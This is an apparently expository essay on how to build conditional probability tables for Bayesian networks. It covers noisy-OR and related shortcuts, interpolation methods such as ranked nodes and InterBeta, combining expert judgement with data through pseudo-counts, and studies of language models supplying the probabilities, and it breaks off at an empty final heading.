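The mistake is hard to notice in the overall cancellation rate. Suppose there is fog on 10% of mornings, the radar is broken on 5%, the two are unrelated and there is never any wind. The company then cancels 3.7% of crossings by the captain's figures and 3.3% by the noisy-OR. But if the radar is known to be broken and the crossing is cancelled, the probability of fog is 50% by the captain's figures and 23% by the noisy-OR.

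Some causes work only together. A bank box that needs two keys never opens with one, so each key has a strength of zero, and the noisy-OR gives a zero probability of opening even with both. A noisy-AND would suit the box but not the ferry, because fog sometimes stops a crossing even when the radar works.

Causes can also cancel each other out. Too much insulin can push a diabetic patient's blood sugar outside the normal range, and so can a large sugary drink. If each alone does so 80% of the time, the noisy-OR gives a 96% chance of an abnormal level when both occur, although the patient may well be fine. *An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering* (Woudenberg, van der Gaag and Rademaker, 2015) proposes a separate rule for such causes.

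Assuming independence overstates the combined probability of an effect when its causes fail for the same reason. Two smoke alarms that each wake a household in 80% of fires will together wake it in 96% if their failures are independent. If both run on mains electricity and fail only during power cuts, the figure stays at 80%.

An analyst can look for such problems by asking experts about pairs of causes. But analysts use the noisy-OR partly to spare experts questions with several conditions, as Woudenberg and colleagues note. Ten causes also form 45 pairs, so the analyst first needs to ask, in ordinary language, which causes might help or hinder each other.

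### How often the rule fits real models

*Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks* (2006) describes an algorithm that fits a noisy-MAX to an existing table. Blomaard and colleagues report that it fitted as many as half of the tables well in two of the three networks tested. An analyst who used a noisy-MAX for every table would therefore often be wrong. The result is also a best case, because the algorithm had the whole table, whereas an expert would supply only the strengths.

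Blomaard and colleagues also describe a network for the early detection of classical swine fever in pigs. A leaky noisy-OR version needed 348 numbers instead of 470, a reduction of 26%. This is modest next to the reduction from 16 to 5 for the car, because the rule saves much only where a node has many parents. With two yes-or-no causes, it needs three numbers instead of four. More could be saved in the jaundice model of Bielza and Gómez, where the noisy-OR and the other shortcuts cut one table by almost 98%.

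The researchers on the swine fever project cautiously concluded that the noisy-OR was suitable for diagnosis. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* (2010) reports that a noisy-OR version of a hand-built network performed no worse than the original on real data. This is probably the same project, so the two results should not count as separate evidence. Average performance is also a weak test of the independence assumption, because cases with several causes at once are usually rare and errors in them have little effect on the average.

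In *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks*, Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2015) show mathematically that careless use of the noisy-OR can make a network's output poorly calibrated, and identify conditions under which this happens. Outside those conditions, they consider it reasonable to use the rule for convenience even when its assumptions are false.

The strengths can be wrong even where the rule is right. Kaemingk shows that in this case the probability of the effect changes linearly with each strength. If the mechanic puts the battery's strength ten points too high, the probability is 9.5 points too high in the row with only a bad battery, 4.75 points in the row with battery and water, and 1.3 points in the row with all four faults. The error is smaller when other causes are present, but it affects eight of the 16 rows, while a single wrong answer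 in a full table would affect only one.

### Letting some causes share a mechanism

*Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, a 2025 paper by Drury, Barons and Smith, offers a compromise between a full table and complete independence. Parents that interact share a mechanism, and only the mechanisms have to be independent. The mapping from parents to mechanisms is "surjective", meaning that every mechanism has at least one parent.

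For the ferry, fog and the broken radar could share a mechanism, while wind, ice, the engine fault and the missing crew member would each have their own. If any one active mechanism is enough to stop the ferry, the captain gives eight numbers, four for fog and radar (including the 1% for a morning with nothing wrong) and one strength for each of the other four causes. The leaky noisy-OR needs seven numbers, the earlier graph with two extra nodes needs 20, and the full table needs 64. The eight numbers can reproduce the captain's figures for fog, wind and radar to within about one percentage point.

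The method resembles divorcing, but a mechanism need not correspond to anything in the world. The analyst therefore doesn't have to define "bad weather", but some questions become ambiguous, as Drury and his co-authors concede. The ferry company can avoid this problem because any active mechanism stops the crossing, so the analyst can ask how often the captain would cancel in fog with a broken radar and nothing else wrong. With a more complicated function, the analyst may have no such question to ask.

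One suggestion is to start with fixed rules inside each group of causes and add probabilities only if the experts object. For example, either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to keep honey bees from foraging, so an "or" rule could combine them into one mechanism. Sorting the six causes in a noisy-OR into three such groups reduces the number of probabilities to elicit from six to three. The experts then have to accept that heavy rain alone keeps bees from foraging as often as rain and wind together.

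The paper calls the usual independence assumption "excessively strong" and says it has been unsatisfactory in many practical applications. The noisy-MAX study suggests the assumption is sometimes adequate, so an analyst could reasonably start with it and group only the causes that an expert says interact.

### Five shortcuts on the same table

In their review of structural shortcuts, Drury and colleagues compared five methods on the 24-row anxiety table used earlier to illustrate divorcing. They already knew the probabilities in the table, which comes from a Spanish model of heart disease risk. It gives the probability of anxiety for each combination of depression, high blood pressure, sex and sleep (under six hours, six to nine, or over nine). The model's builders estimated its tables from 205,087 records of working adults, mostly from annual health checks between 2012 and 2016.

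The five methods were pruning, divorcing, independent causes, the surjective version and the simple canonical model. In the simple canonical model, a fixed rule sorts all the rows into two groups and every row in a group has the same probability, so the model needs only two numbers, however many parents there are.

For each method, Drury and colleagues used a computer to search for the version closest to the known table. They measured the error in each row by the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no quantity is the difference between the true and approximate probabilities of "yes", and added up the 24 errors. The last two columns below follow from their published tables.

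| Method | Numbers needed | Numbers saved | Summed error | Average error per row, in points | Largest error in a row, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple canonical model | 2 | 22 | 1.27 | 5.3 | 25.0 |
| Divorcing | 8 | 16 | 0.51 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| Independent causes | 9 | 15 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| Pruning | 12 | 12 | 0.65 | 2.7 | 10.5 |
| Surjective version | 14 | 10 | 0.37 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

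Using the best single number for all 24 rows would give an average error of 9.2 points, and all five methods do much better. Pruning does worse than divorcing on average, even though it needs four more numbers. Divorcing slightly outperformed independent causes in Drury and colleagues' own scores, although they write the opposite.

These results are best cases, because the computer chose the numbers using the full table. An analyst who needs a shortcut has no such table and must rely on an expert's judgement. The computer also chose the structure, from more than eight million ways to split the rows for the simple canonical model and 32,767 functions for independent causes. No expert could search through so many, and the best function may make no sense to her. These two methods probably benefited most of the five from the computer's help, since deciding which parent to prune, for example,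 takes only four comparisons.

The best structures also model anxiety differently. Divorcing did best with high blood pressure and long sleep combined in one node. The surjective version did best with high blood pressure on its own and the other three parents sharing a mechanism. If the computer had identified which factors really interact, the two methods should have grouped the parents similarly.

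Divorcing does well partly because it exactly matches four unusual rows, those for people with high blood pressure who sleep more than nine hours. It uses four of its eight numbers for these rows. Two of the rows, for men with and without depression, have a "true" probability of exactly 50%, while no row outside the four is above 30%. The model's builders used a method that gives 50% to any row without records, so these two values may reflect missing data. These two rows account for 0.50 of the simple canonical model's summed error of 1.27.

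Oddly, depression in this table is also associated with less anxiety among women in every comparison, but mostly with more among men. For women with normal blood pressure and six to nine hours of sleep, for example, the figure is 1.7% with depression and 3.7% without. A noisy-OR could not represent both patterns, because a cause's strength cannot be positive for one sex and negative for the other. Drury and colleagues tested the general form of independent causes, in which the computer could choose the function, so their result does not show how well an ordinary noisy-OR would do.

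The scores weight every row equally, although far more people sleep six to nine hours than over nine. A two-point error also counts the same at 4% as at 50%. Drury and colleagues preferred this measure to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because experts find extreme probabilities hard to judge, and the divergence penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. But for women who sleep six to nine hours and have neither depression nor high blood pressure, divorcing puts the probability of anxiety at 5.7% instead of 3.7%. That raises the odds by more than half, which by Chan and Darwiche's result could substantially change other probabilities in the network.

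Apart from the simple canonical model, the methods differ by at most 1.2 points in average error. Experts are rarely that precise. In the pollinator study, their plausible ranges for a single probability were about 30 points wide or more. For a table like this one, choosing the method whose questions the expert can answer best would make more sense than choosing the one with the lowest average error. The surjective version needs 14 numbers, 12 of them for combinations of three conditions, so its small advantage could easily disappear in an interview.

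Drury and colleagues recommend first pruning any parent with little influence, then trying divorcing or independent causes, and using the surjective version if important interactions remain. They advise against the simple canonical model unless the system is close to deterministic. Their results are consistent with this advice but come from one node in one network. They plan a stronger test that compares a model that uses shortcuts with one for the same problem that experts have filled in completely.

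## Filling a table from a few elicited rows

The two cancer specialists who supplied the oesophagus model's probabilities assessed some rows by comparing them with rows they had already judged. After judging how deeply a short polypoid tumour would have grown into the wall, they said that patients with an ulcerating tumour of the same length were 10% worse off. Van der Gaag and colleagues called such a comparison a trend, and encouraged the specialists to offer one wherever it seemed natural.

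The model has four levels of depth, from T1 to T4. The analysts and specialists agreed that "10% worse off" meant that a tenth of the patients at each of the first three levels would have had a tumour one level deeper if it had been ulcerating. Suppose the row for polypoid tumours is 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. Then 0.02 moves from T1 to T2, 0.03 from T2 to T3, and 0.04 from T3 to T4. The row for ulcerating tumours becomes 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.14, and the specialists have given one number for it instead of three.

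Van der Gaag (2002) reports that trends supplied 65 of the model's 267 rows, across 12 of its 39 variables, with shifts of up to 20% in either direction. A trend has little effect on a row that is already bad. If 10% of patients are at T3 and 80% at T4, "10% worse off" raises the share at T4 only to 81%. The analyst should check that the specialists mean this before applying one trend to several rows.

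Other methods similarly fill whole tables from a few elicited rows. They keep every arrow in the graph and compute the remaining rows by assuming that the child's states have an order, such as low to high, and that each parent influences the child in a consistent direction.

*Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, by the Australian defence researcher Balaram Das, uses the efficiency of a small company as an example. Efficiency depends on the staff's morale and training and on the managers' expertise. Each of these four quantities has five states, from very low to very high, so the table for efficiency has 125 rows and 500 free numbers.

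### Averaging the rows

Das thinks many of the 125 questions would only confuse an expert, who would struggle to imagine a company with very high morale, untrained staff and incompetent managers. His weighted sum algorithm therefore uses only compatible combinations. For each state of each parent, the expert imagines the other parents in the states most likely to go with it. This takes at most 15 rows, or five if each level of morale goes with the same level of training and expertise.

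The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The computer then averages the compatible rows:

$$P(x\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_j w_j\,P(x\mid \text{parent } j \text{ in state } y_j,\ \text{others compatible}).$$

Suppose morale has a weight of 0.5 and the other two parents 0.25 each. The row for a company with only morale in its favour is then the mean of the rows for an excellent company and a terrible one. In Das's example, an excellent company has an 80% chance of very high efficiency and a terrible one has an 80% chance of very low efficiency. The resulting row gives a 40% chance of each extreme and only a 3% chance of average efficiency.

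Das sees the two peaks as a fair description of a confusing case. The peaks would be right if morale alone determined efficiency in half of such companies and the other factors determined it in the rest. But if good morale partly makes up for bad training, middling efficiency should be likely, and the algorithm makes it the least likely result.

He did not check his computed tables against tables from another source, because such sources are rare. He defends the algorithm on the grounds that it imitates how people judge an unfamiliar case, by starting from familiar ones and adjusting. This is a weak defence, since anchoring on a familiar case is also a known cause of error.

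In *Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* (2008), Wisse, van Gosliga and colleagues instead interpolate between neighbouring rows. Their method is called EBBN (Elicitation for Bayesian Belief Networks), and the Dutch research organisation TNO sets out the steps in a patent application, *Automated entry of conditional probability data for a decision support apparatus* (2009).

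For each state of the child, the expert names the combination of parent states that makes it most likely and gives the full row for that combination. The computer presents the highest state first, then the lowest, then the second highest, so that she does not anchor on a similar answer she has just given. She also judges how likely the child's highest and lowest states are when one parent is at its best and the others are at their worst. The computer calculates the weights from these answers.

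Every parent then gets a position between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). In the company with only high morale, morale is at 1 and the other two parents are at 0, so their average position is 1/3. The computer can find a distribution for any position by interpolating linearly between the elicited rows. It averages the distributions between 1/3 and 1 for morale, and those between 0 and 1/3 for training and for expertise, then combines the three results by weight. With Das's rows and weights, low efficiency is the most likely result, at 32%, and average efficiency has a probability of 21%.

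### Moving a curve

The ranked nodes method, which Fenton, Neil and Caballero published in 2007, requires no elicited rows. Laitila and Virtanen (2022) explain in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* that each state takes up an equal part of a scale from 0 to 1. With five states, "very low" is centred on 0.1 and "very high" on 0.9. For the company with only high morale, the weighted average of the parents' positions is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5. The computer centres a normal (bell-shaped) curve there, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the area under the curve over each state's part of the scale as that state's probability.

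The expert supplies three weights and the width of the curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.15, average efficiency gets a probability of 50%. The full method repeats the calculation for several points within each parent's interval and averages the results, which spreads the probabilities a little more. An analyst can also replace the weighted average with a rule that leans towards the weakest parent, leans towards the strongest, or blends the two.

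Functional interpolation, which Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang proposed in 2014, requires much more from the expert. She gives a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states, or $2^n$ rows for $n$ parents. The computer fits a normal curve to each row and interpolates the means and variances to fill in the rest. For the company, the expert gives eight rows, including the kind that Das believes she cannot imagine. With ten parents she would give 1,024. If all the parents are yes-or-no quantities, these rows are the whole table, so the method saves her no work.

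InterBeta, which Mascaro and Woodberry described in 2020, asks for only two rows, one with every parent at its best and one with every parent at its worst. The computer fits a beta distribution to each. This is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ moves the curve towards 1, and raising $\beta$ moves it towards 0. Every other row has a weight $W$, from 0 for the worst row to 1 for the best, and its curve has the parameters

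$$\alpha=W\alpha_{\text{best}}+(1-W)\alpha_{\text{worst}},\qquad \beta=W\beta_{\text{best}}+(1-W)\beta_{\text{worst}}.$$

For Das's company, a curve with $\alpha$ = 7 and $\beta$ = 1 comes close to the best row, and one with $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 7 comes close to the worst. When only morale is high, the weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. Then $\alpha$ = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, and $\beta$ is also 4. The curve is symmetrical, and the area under its middle fifth gives a 42% probability of average efficiency.

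The next table compares the results for this company, in per cent. The second column uses Laitila and Virtanen's count of the numbers each method needs for three parents and five states.

| Method | Numbers from the expert | Very low | Low | Average | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 23 | 40 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| EBBN | 26 | 18 | 32 | 21 | 19 | 10 |
| Ranked nodes | 4 | 2 | 23 | 50 | 23 | 2 |
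| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | 3 | 26 | 42 | 26 | 3 |

The chance of average efficiency ranges from 3% to 50% across the methods, even though they all use the same weights. Each method makes its own assumption about how good and bad influences combine, and the expert's weights don't show whether she shares it. The analyst could ask her for this one row, which takes four numbers, and choose the method that comes closest to her answer.

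InterBeta also pulls the interpolated rows towards one of the expert's two rows if she is much surer about it, because that row has larger parameters. Suppose the best row had parameters of 28 and 4, which have the same mean as 7 and 1 but a narrower curve. The halfway row would then have parameters of 14.5 and 5.5, and its mean would be 0.725 instead of 0.5. Interpolating the mean and variance directly would avoid this, but Barons and colleagues found no clear winner between the two approaches in their experiments.

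### Where the weights come from

Barons and colleagues suggest asking for weights in ordinary language. After giving the best and worst rows for household food security, an expert might say that food availability is the most important factor and physical access is 80% as important. These questions are easy to answer, but "important" is vague. The expert could mean the difference between the best and worst access imaginable, which the calculation requires, or the differences she usually sees between households. Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured protocol for eliciting weights.

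Analysts who use ranked nodes often find the weights by trial and error, changing them until the expert accepts the table. Laitila and Virtanen offer a more systematic method. In their example, an employee's success at a task depends on skill, concentration and how easy the task is. The expert considers six cases, three in which one parent is at its worst and the others are at their best, and three in which one is at its best and the others are at their worst. For each case, she names only the two most likely levels of success.

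For an employee who lacks only skill, she answers medium, then high. If success depended on a weighted average, this answer would put the weight of skill between 0.38 and 0.50, but her answer for an employee who has only skill would put it between 0.14 and 0.25. No weight fits both answers, so the software rejects the weighted average without having asked her for any probabilities. The rule that leans towards the weakest parent can reproduce her most likely levels, because she believes that one weakness hurts more than one strength helps.

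The procedure can also show that ranked nodes won't work. The two most likely states in a row from ranked nodes are always next to each other. When the parents and child have the same number of states and every parent is at "medium", the child's most likely state must be "medium". An expert who disagrees will never find suitable weights.

The least demanding method needs three numbers for Das's company. *Facilitating the elicitation of beliefs for use in Bayesian Belief modelling* (Hassall, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes software called ACE, in which the expert enters the weight of each parent and the direction of its influence. ACE then computes a draft table that the expert can edit. The drafts are crude. The company with only high morale gets a 20% chance of each of the five levels of efficiency. A company that is excellent in every way gets only a 36% chance of very high efficiency,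 where Das's expert said 80%. The middle level of efficiency gets 20% in every row.

Hassall and colleagues intend the draft only as a starting point. But experts hardly changed the drafts this software produced, so its crude assumptions can easily remain in the finished model.

### Rebuilding tables that experts had completed

Blomaard and colleagues compared InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation on 34 tables that experts had already filled in. Sixteen came from the polar bear model, seven from the food security study (one for each of the five experts and two that combined their answers) and 11 from the honey bee node of the pollinator study. The 34 tables therefore cover only 18 nodes. The researchers also simulated tables with one child and three parents, but used these only to compare versions of InterBeta.

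They treated each expert table as the truth and measured the error in each row by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true row is $p$ and the computed row is $q$, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The largest table describes sea ice for the polar bears and has 72 rows with four states each. The results below are averaged over those rows.

| Method | Numbers from the expert | Average divergence | Rows with the right most likely state |
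|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each parent state | 18 | 0.12 | 74% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for each row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation, three versions | 32 | 0.25–0.38 | 61–71% |

Blomaard and colleagues recommend InterBeta with parent weights. On this table, three weights reduce the divergence by 41% (they write "nearly 30%", which does not match their figures). Adding a weight for every parent state reduces it only slightly more. The 11 numbers replace 288 table entries, 216 of them free.

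A divergence of 0.13 is still large. For a yes-or-no quantity, it is equivalent to estimating 74% when the true probability is 50%, whereas a divergence of 0.03 is equivalent to estimating 62%. InterBeta with parent weights also got the most likely state wrong in 17 of the 72 rows.

InterBeta looks better on the sea ice table than it does overall. The version of functional interpolation that uses beta curves was more accurate than InterBeta with parent weights on 20 of the 23 polar bear and food security tables, but it had the advantage of using more elicited rows, including eight of the 12 in each food security table. It requires all eight rows of each honey bee table, so its perfect score there is not evidence of accuracy. The ranked nodes method was more accurate than InterBeta with parent weights on nine of the 16 polar bear tables but far less accurate on all seven food security tables.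 The case for InterBeta is therefore that it is accurate for the few rows it requires, although other methods are often more accurate.

Even the number of values that experts must supply for ranked nodes is open to dispute. Blomaard and colleagues count 16 for the sea ice table, whereas Laitila and Virtanen's formula gives four. By the lower count, ranked nodes required the fewest values of any method in the comparison.

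Blomaard and colleagues also tried adding a row to InterBeta with the parents in their middle states. Without weights, this made the result worse on all 16 polar bear tables. On the sea ice table, the divergence rose from 0.23 to 1.03. With parent weights, the extra row improved the result on two tables and worsened it on 14. A correct row should not make the results so much worse, so the problem probably lies in how the method fits the other rows around it.

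### Inputs that no expert supplied

In this test, a computer searched for the weights that best reproduced the known table and chose the best-fitting version of each method. Barons and colleagues did the same in their earlier study of InterBeta and admit that they "pretended" experts could give perfect weights. Only the best and worst rows came from real answers, so the divergence of 0.23 on the sea ice table is closer to what an analyst could expect in practice than the 0.13.

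If the expert mistakenly gives morale a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the InterBeta row for the company with only high morale has parameters of 2.8 and 5.2, and the most likely efficiency falls from average to low. This mistake affects nearly every row of the table, while a mistake in one row of a fully elicited table affects only that row.

Blomaard and colleagues count a weight as one number, just as they count a probability. But an expert can at least compare a probability with cases she remembers, whereas nobody has ever observed a weight. Their 78 numbers for the most accurate version of InterBeta include 70 weights for individual rows, which they assume an expert can give to two decimal places. She would have to think about every combination of parent states to do that, which is the work the method was supposed to spare her.

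However, Blomaard and colleagues point out that a computed table could be closer to the truth than a full table elicited from a tired expert. Comparing only the two tables cannot show which is closer.

Experts have supplied the inputs themselves in a few projects. According to Laitila and Virtanen, Fenton, Neil and Caballero compared ranked nodes with filling in a table by hand in a case study on the reliability of electronic components. They found that the manual method was laborious and gave inconsistent probabilities, while ranked nodes gave a consistent table with much less work. But any table generated from a single formula will be consistent, whether or not it is accurate, and Fenton, Neil and Caballero had invented the method themselves. Das says that experts on defence projects found it instinctive to give weights, which suggests they were comfortable with the task but doesn't show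 that the results were accurate.

In 2025, Blomaard and colleagues still listed a trial of InterBeta with real experts as a key next step. They suggest giving some groups the full table and others the shorter methods, then timing each group and testing its calibration.

Such a trial could include ExtraBeta, a version of InterBeta for experts who have never seen the best or worst case. The expert picks two familiar combinations, one fairly good and one fairly bad, and the computer extends the line between them in both directions. On the simulated tables where all the parents had equal influence, more than half of the possible pairs of rows gave better results than the best and worst rows.

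However, the two rows need to be far apart. Suppose they have weights 0.6 and 0.4 and parameters (5, 3) and (3, 5). Extending the line to the worst row gives $\alpha = -1$, but a beta distribution's parameters must be positive. Blomaard and colleagues advise guiding experts towards very different rows, but the experts may then again have to assess cases they do not know.

### Dominant and interacting parents

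A method that weights parents can handle one with much more influence than the others. Income dominates the food security table, and InterBeta does badly there when it treats all three parents alike. Weighting the parents reduces the divergence from 0.18 to 0.03 on the experts' combined table, in which each expert counts equally.

Weights can't represent a parent that dominates in only one of its states, such as the railway line that makes every train late when it is closed. For a closed line to produce the worst row by itself, it needs a weight of 1, which leaves 0 for all the other faults, so they would have no effect even when the line is open. TNO's software lets the expert mark a parent as dominant in its best or worst state and copies the corresponding row wherever that state occurs. InterBeta can do something similar by combining the weights with a geometric mean, which is zero if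 any parent is at its worst. But this makes every parent dominant in its worst state, and Blomaard and colleagues recommend the ordinary average.

Parents that strengthen each other's effects are a harder problem. The ferry captain put the chance of cancellation at 1% with nothing wrong, 20% with fog alone, 10% with a broken radar alone, and 90% with both. If a method fills the middle rows with weighted averages of the best and worst rows, and the weights for fog and radar add up to 1, one of those weights must be at least one half. The method then gives a chance of at least 45% for either fog alone or a broken radar alone, well above the captain's figures. Using a separate weight for each row would solve the problem, as would asking him for the rows that don't fit and keeping his answers in the table.

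Some parent variables reverse the effect of others. Barons and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a switch that, when on, makes good influences bad. Sex came close to this in the anxiety table, where it mostly reversed the effect of depression. No single order of the states fits both sexes, and changing the parent weights cannot fix that.

An analyst can split such a table and fill each part separately, which the ranked nodes method explicitly allows. With InterBeta, she would ask for a best row, a worst row and three weights for each of the two sexes. That would take 10 numbers instead of 24, but it would still miss the comparisons in which depressed men were less anxious than other men.

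## Combining judgement with data, and asking a language model instead of an expert

The shortcuts described so far reduce the number of questions an expert must answer. An analyst can also accept rough answers and use data to correct them. Records are often too few to fill a table alone, as at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, but even a few cases can improve a row that an expert has already estimated.

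The physician in Shenoy's example estimates that 70% of patients with the pathological state have the symptom. Suppose a hospital later confirms the state in five patients, only two of whom had the symptom. Those five cases alone give an estimate of 40%. They are too few to rely on, but keeping the estimate at 70% would ignore them.

### Judgements as imaginary patients

The usual solution is to treat the judgement as if it summarised a number of patients, α, whom the physician had already counted. With α = 10, her row of 0.7 and 0.3 stands for seven imaginary patients with the symptom and three without it. Statisticians call these numbers pseudo-counts. The analyst adds the real patients and divides by the total:

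$$\frac{7+2}{10+5}=0.60,\qquad \frac{3+3}{10+5}=0.40.$$

In general, if the expert gives state $i$ a probability of $q_i$, and $c_i$ of the $N$ real cases in that row are in state $i$, the new entry is

$$p_i=\frac{\alpha q_i+c_i}{\alpha+N}.$$

This is a weighted average of the judgement and the observed share. In the example, the judgement has a weight of 10/15 and the data 5/15. The two would count equally after ten real patients, and after 1,000 the judgement would hardly matter.

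The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the expert's uncertainty about the row is described by a Dirichlet distribution. This distribution gives each possible row $(p_1,\dots,p_m)$ a density proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha q_i-1}$. Observing the real cases multiplies the density by $\prod_i p_i^{c_i}$. The product is another Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha q_i+c_i$ in place of $\alpha q_i$, and its mean is the formula above.

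Pseudo-counts also prevent false zeros. If none of the five patients had the symptom, the data alone would give a probability of 0, while the formula gives 7/15, or 47%. A row with no records keeps the expert's numbers. An analyst without an expert can start from equal probabilities, and a row without records then stays at 50%. This may have happened in the Spanish anxiety table.

Most rows of a large table will get few records or none. In the earlier example of ten risk factors, about 349 of 1,000 patient records would fall in the row for no risk factors, but on average only about half a record would fall in the row for three particular factors and no others. So data mostly improve the rows the doctor already knows well, and leave her guesses largely unchanged in the rows she knows least about.

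### Choosing α

The choice of α can change what the physician should do. With α = 10, the five new patients lower her estimate to 60%, which is below the 66.4% threshold for treating patients with the symptom, so she should treat nobody. If α is 37 or more, her estimate stays above the threshold and she should still treat patients with the symptom.

She will probably find α hard to state, because it measures how much weight her opinion should get, and nothing in her experience corresponds directly to that. She may have seen 200 patients with the state, but she remembers the striking ones best and never kept a tally. She has also read textbooks based on thousands of other patients, who may have differed from hers. Her answer should vary from row to row, since she knows some kinds of patient better than others.

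An analyst can instead ask for a plausible range and work out α from its width. For an estimate of 70%, α = 10 corresponds to being 90% sure that the true figure lies between 45% and 90%. With α = 100, the range is about 62% to 77%. α grows roughly with the inverse square of the width, so if an overconfident expert gives a range half as wide as it should be, α will be about four times too large.

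Another approach is to ask how she would revise her estimate after seeing some imaginary data. If she says that finding the symptom in two of five patients would lower her estimate from 70% to 60%, her α is 10. But this requires her to do the updating in her head, which people do badly.

### Asking a language model to fill the tables

A language model can provide the first guess if no expert is available. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They gave language models the graphs and node descriptions of 80 published Bayesian networks from bnRep, an open collection, and asked for every row of every probability table.

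They asked for the probabilities in two ways. In the first, the model gave the probability of one state at a time, and the computer rescaled the answers to add up to one. Answers of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In the second, the model gave the whole row at once, which takes one question however many states there are. Asking state by state worked better for seven of the eight models. This may be because a language model writes its answer from left to right, so each number in a row depends on the numbers before it.

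Nafar and colleagues measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the published network, weighting each row by how often its combination of parent states occurs. They compared the models' answers with several baselines:

- random numbers
- equal probabilities for all the states in a row
- answers to scrambled questions, such as how likely a certain construction time is given lung cancer
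- answers without any description of the nodes
- the probability the model assigned to the word for each state, such as "true", as the next word of its reply

The last of these did worse than random numbers. Equal probabilities were the best baseline, and all five models without extended reasoning beat them when asked state by state. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their simpler counterparts, though o3 still beat equal probabilities when asked state by state. Telling the models not to explain their answers made no difference to the overall results, so an analyst can save money by doing so.

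Equal probabilities are easy to beat. If the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, any answer between 50% and 99.9% for the first state has a smaller divergence than 50%. The result shows that the models' answers contained some information about most of the subjects, but not that they were accurate enough for a decision. Nafar and colleagues also gave every row the same weight, and most models then did worse than equal probabilities if asked for whole rows. The models' answers therefore seem less accurate for rare combinations, which human experts also find difficult.

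Performance varied by subject. On medical networks, most models beat equal probabilities even without descriptions, presumably because the node names were enough. Most struggled with the social and environmental sciences, and in chemical engineering even GPT-4o did worse than equal probabilities. A network for predicting factory dust explosions, with four or five states per node, was also too hard for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best where the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and worst where they were near the middle, which suggests overconfidence.

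### Using the model's answers with data

Nafar and colleagues then used the models' answers as pseudo-counts and added artificial records drawn from the published networks. At sample sizes from 3 to 1,000, this gave smaller divergences than starting from equal probabilities. With three records, it beat tables estimated from 30 records alone. That last comparison overstates the method's advantage, because a table estimated from 30 records has many false zeros, which the divergence penalises very heavily. With 10,000 records, the data alone did best.

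They set α to one divided by the number of records, reasoning that a prior matters less as data accumulate. But the formula already reduces the prior's weight as records accumulate, even with a fixed α. With five records, α is 0.2, and a judgement of 70% moves an observed 40% only to 41%. So the models' answers had almost no influence on rows with data, apart from removing zeros. Most of the gain over equal probabilities must have come from rows without records.

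A more practical test used nine real data sets, in which a network had to predict one variable from the others, such as whether a passenger survived the Titanic. The scores below are averages for GPT-4o's priors. They account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The learned graph came from a search through the data. In the simple graph, each of the other variables has the predicted variable as its only parent.

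| Records | Learned graph, data alone | Learned graph, with prior | Simple graph, data alone | Simple graph, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The priors helped most when data were scarce, and with all the records the difference was not statistically significant. On one data set, about puffins, the prior lowered a perfect score to 0.93. Here α was half the total number of records, so in a row that received half of them, the model's guess counted as much as the data. For the small samples, Nafar and colleagues chose α using the remaining training records, which an analyst with only ten records would not have. They also used the full data to learn the graph. The gains in the first two rows are therefore somewhat overstated.

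### Tests of newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the 80-network test on 2026 models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested several newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and GLM-5, but on single quantities instead of whole tables. They formed panels from five instances of a model, each with a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. In one test, they gave the panels the success rates of various AI agents on hacking tasks and asked them to estimate the rate for one more agent.

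Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the set of tasks, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. These are good results, but the panels were given the success rates of similar agents, and an expert judging a ferry crossing in fog with a broken radar usually has no comparable figures. The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow to trust, since they contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

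Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, the specialists' median estimate was 120 mm, while both models' estimates were about 65 mm. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer. When experts are uncertain, a model's agreement or disagreement with them is only weak evidence of whether it is accurate.

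### Cheap answers and expensive checks

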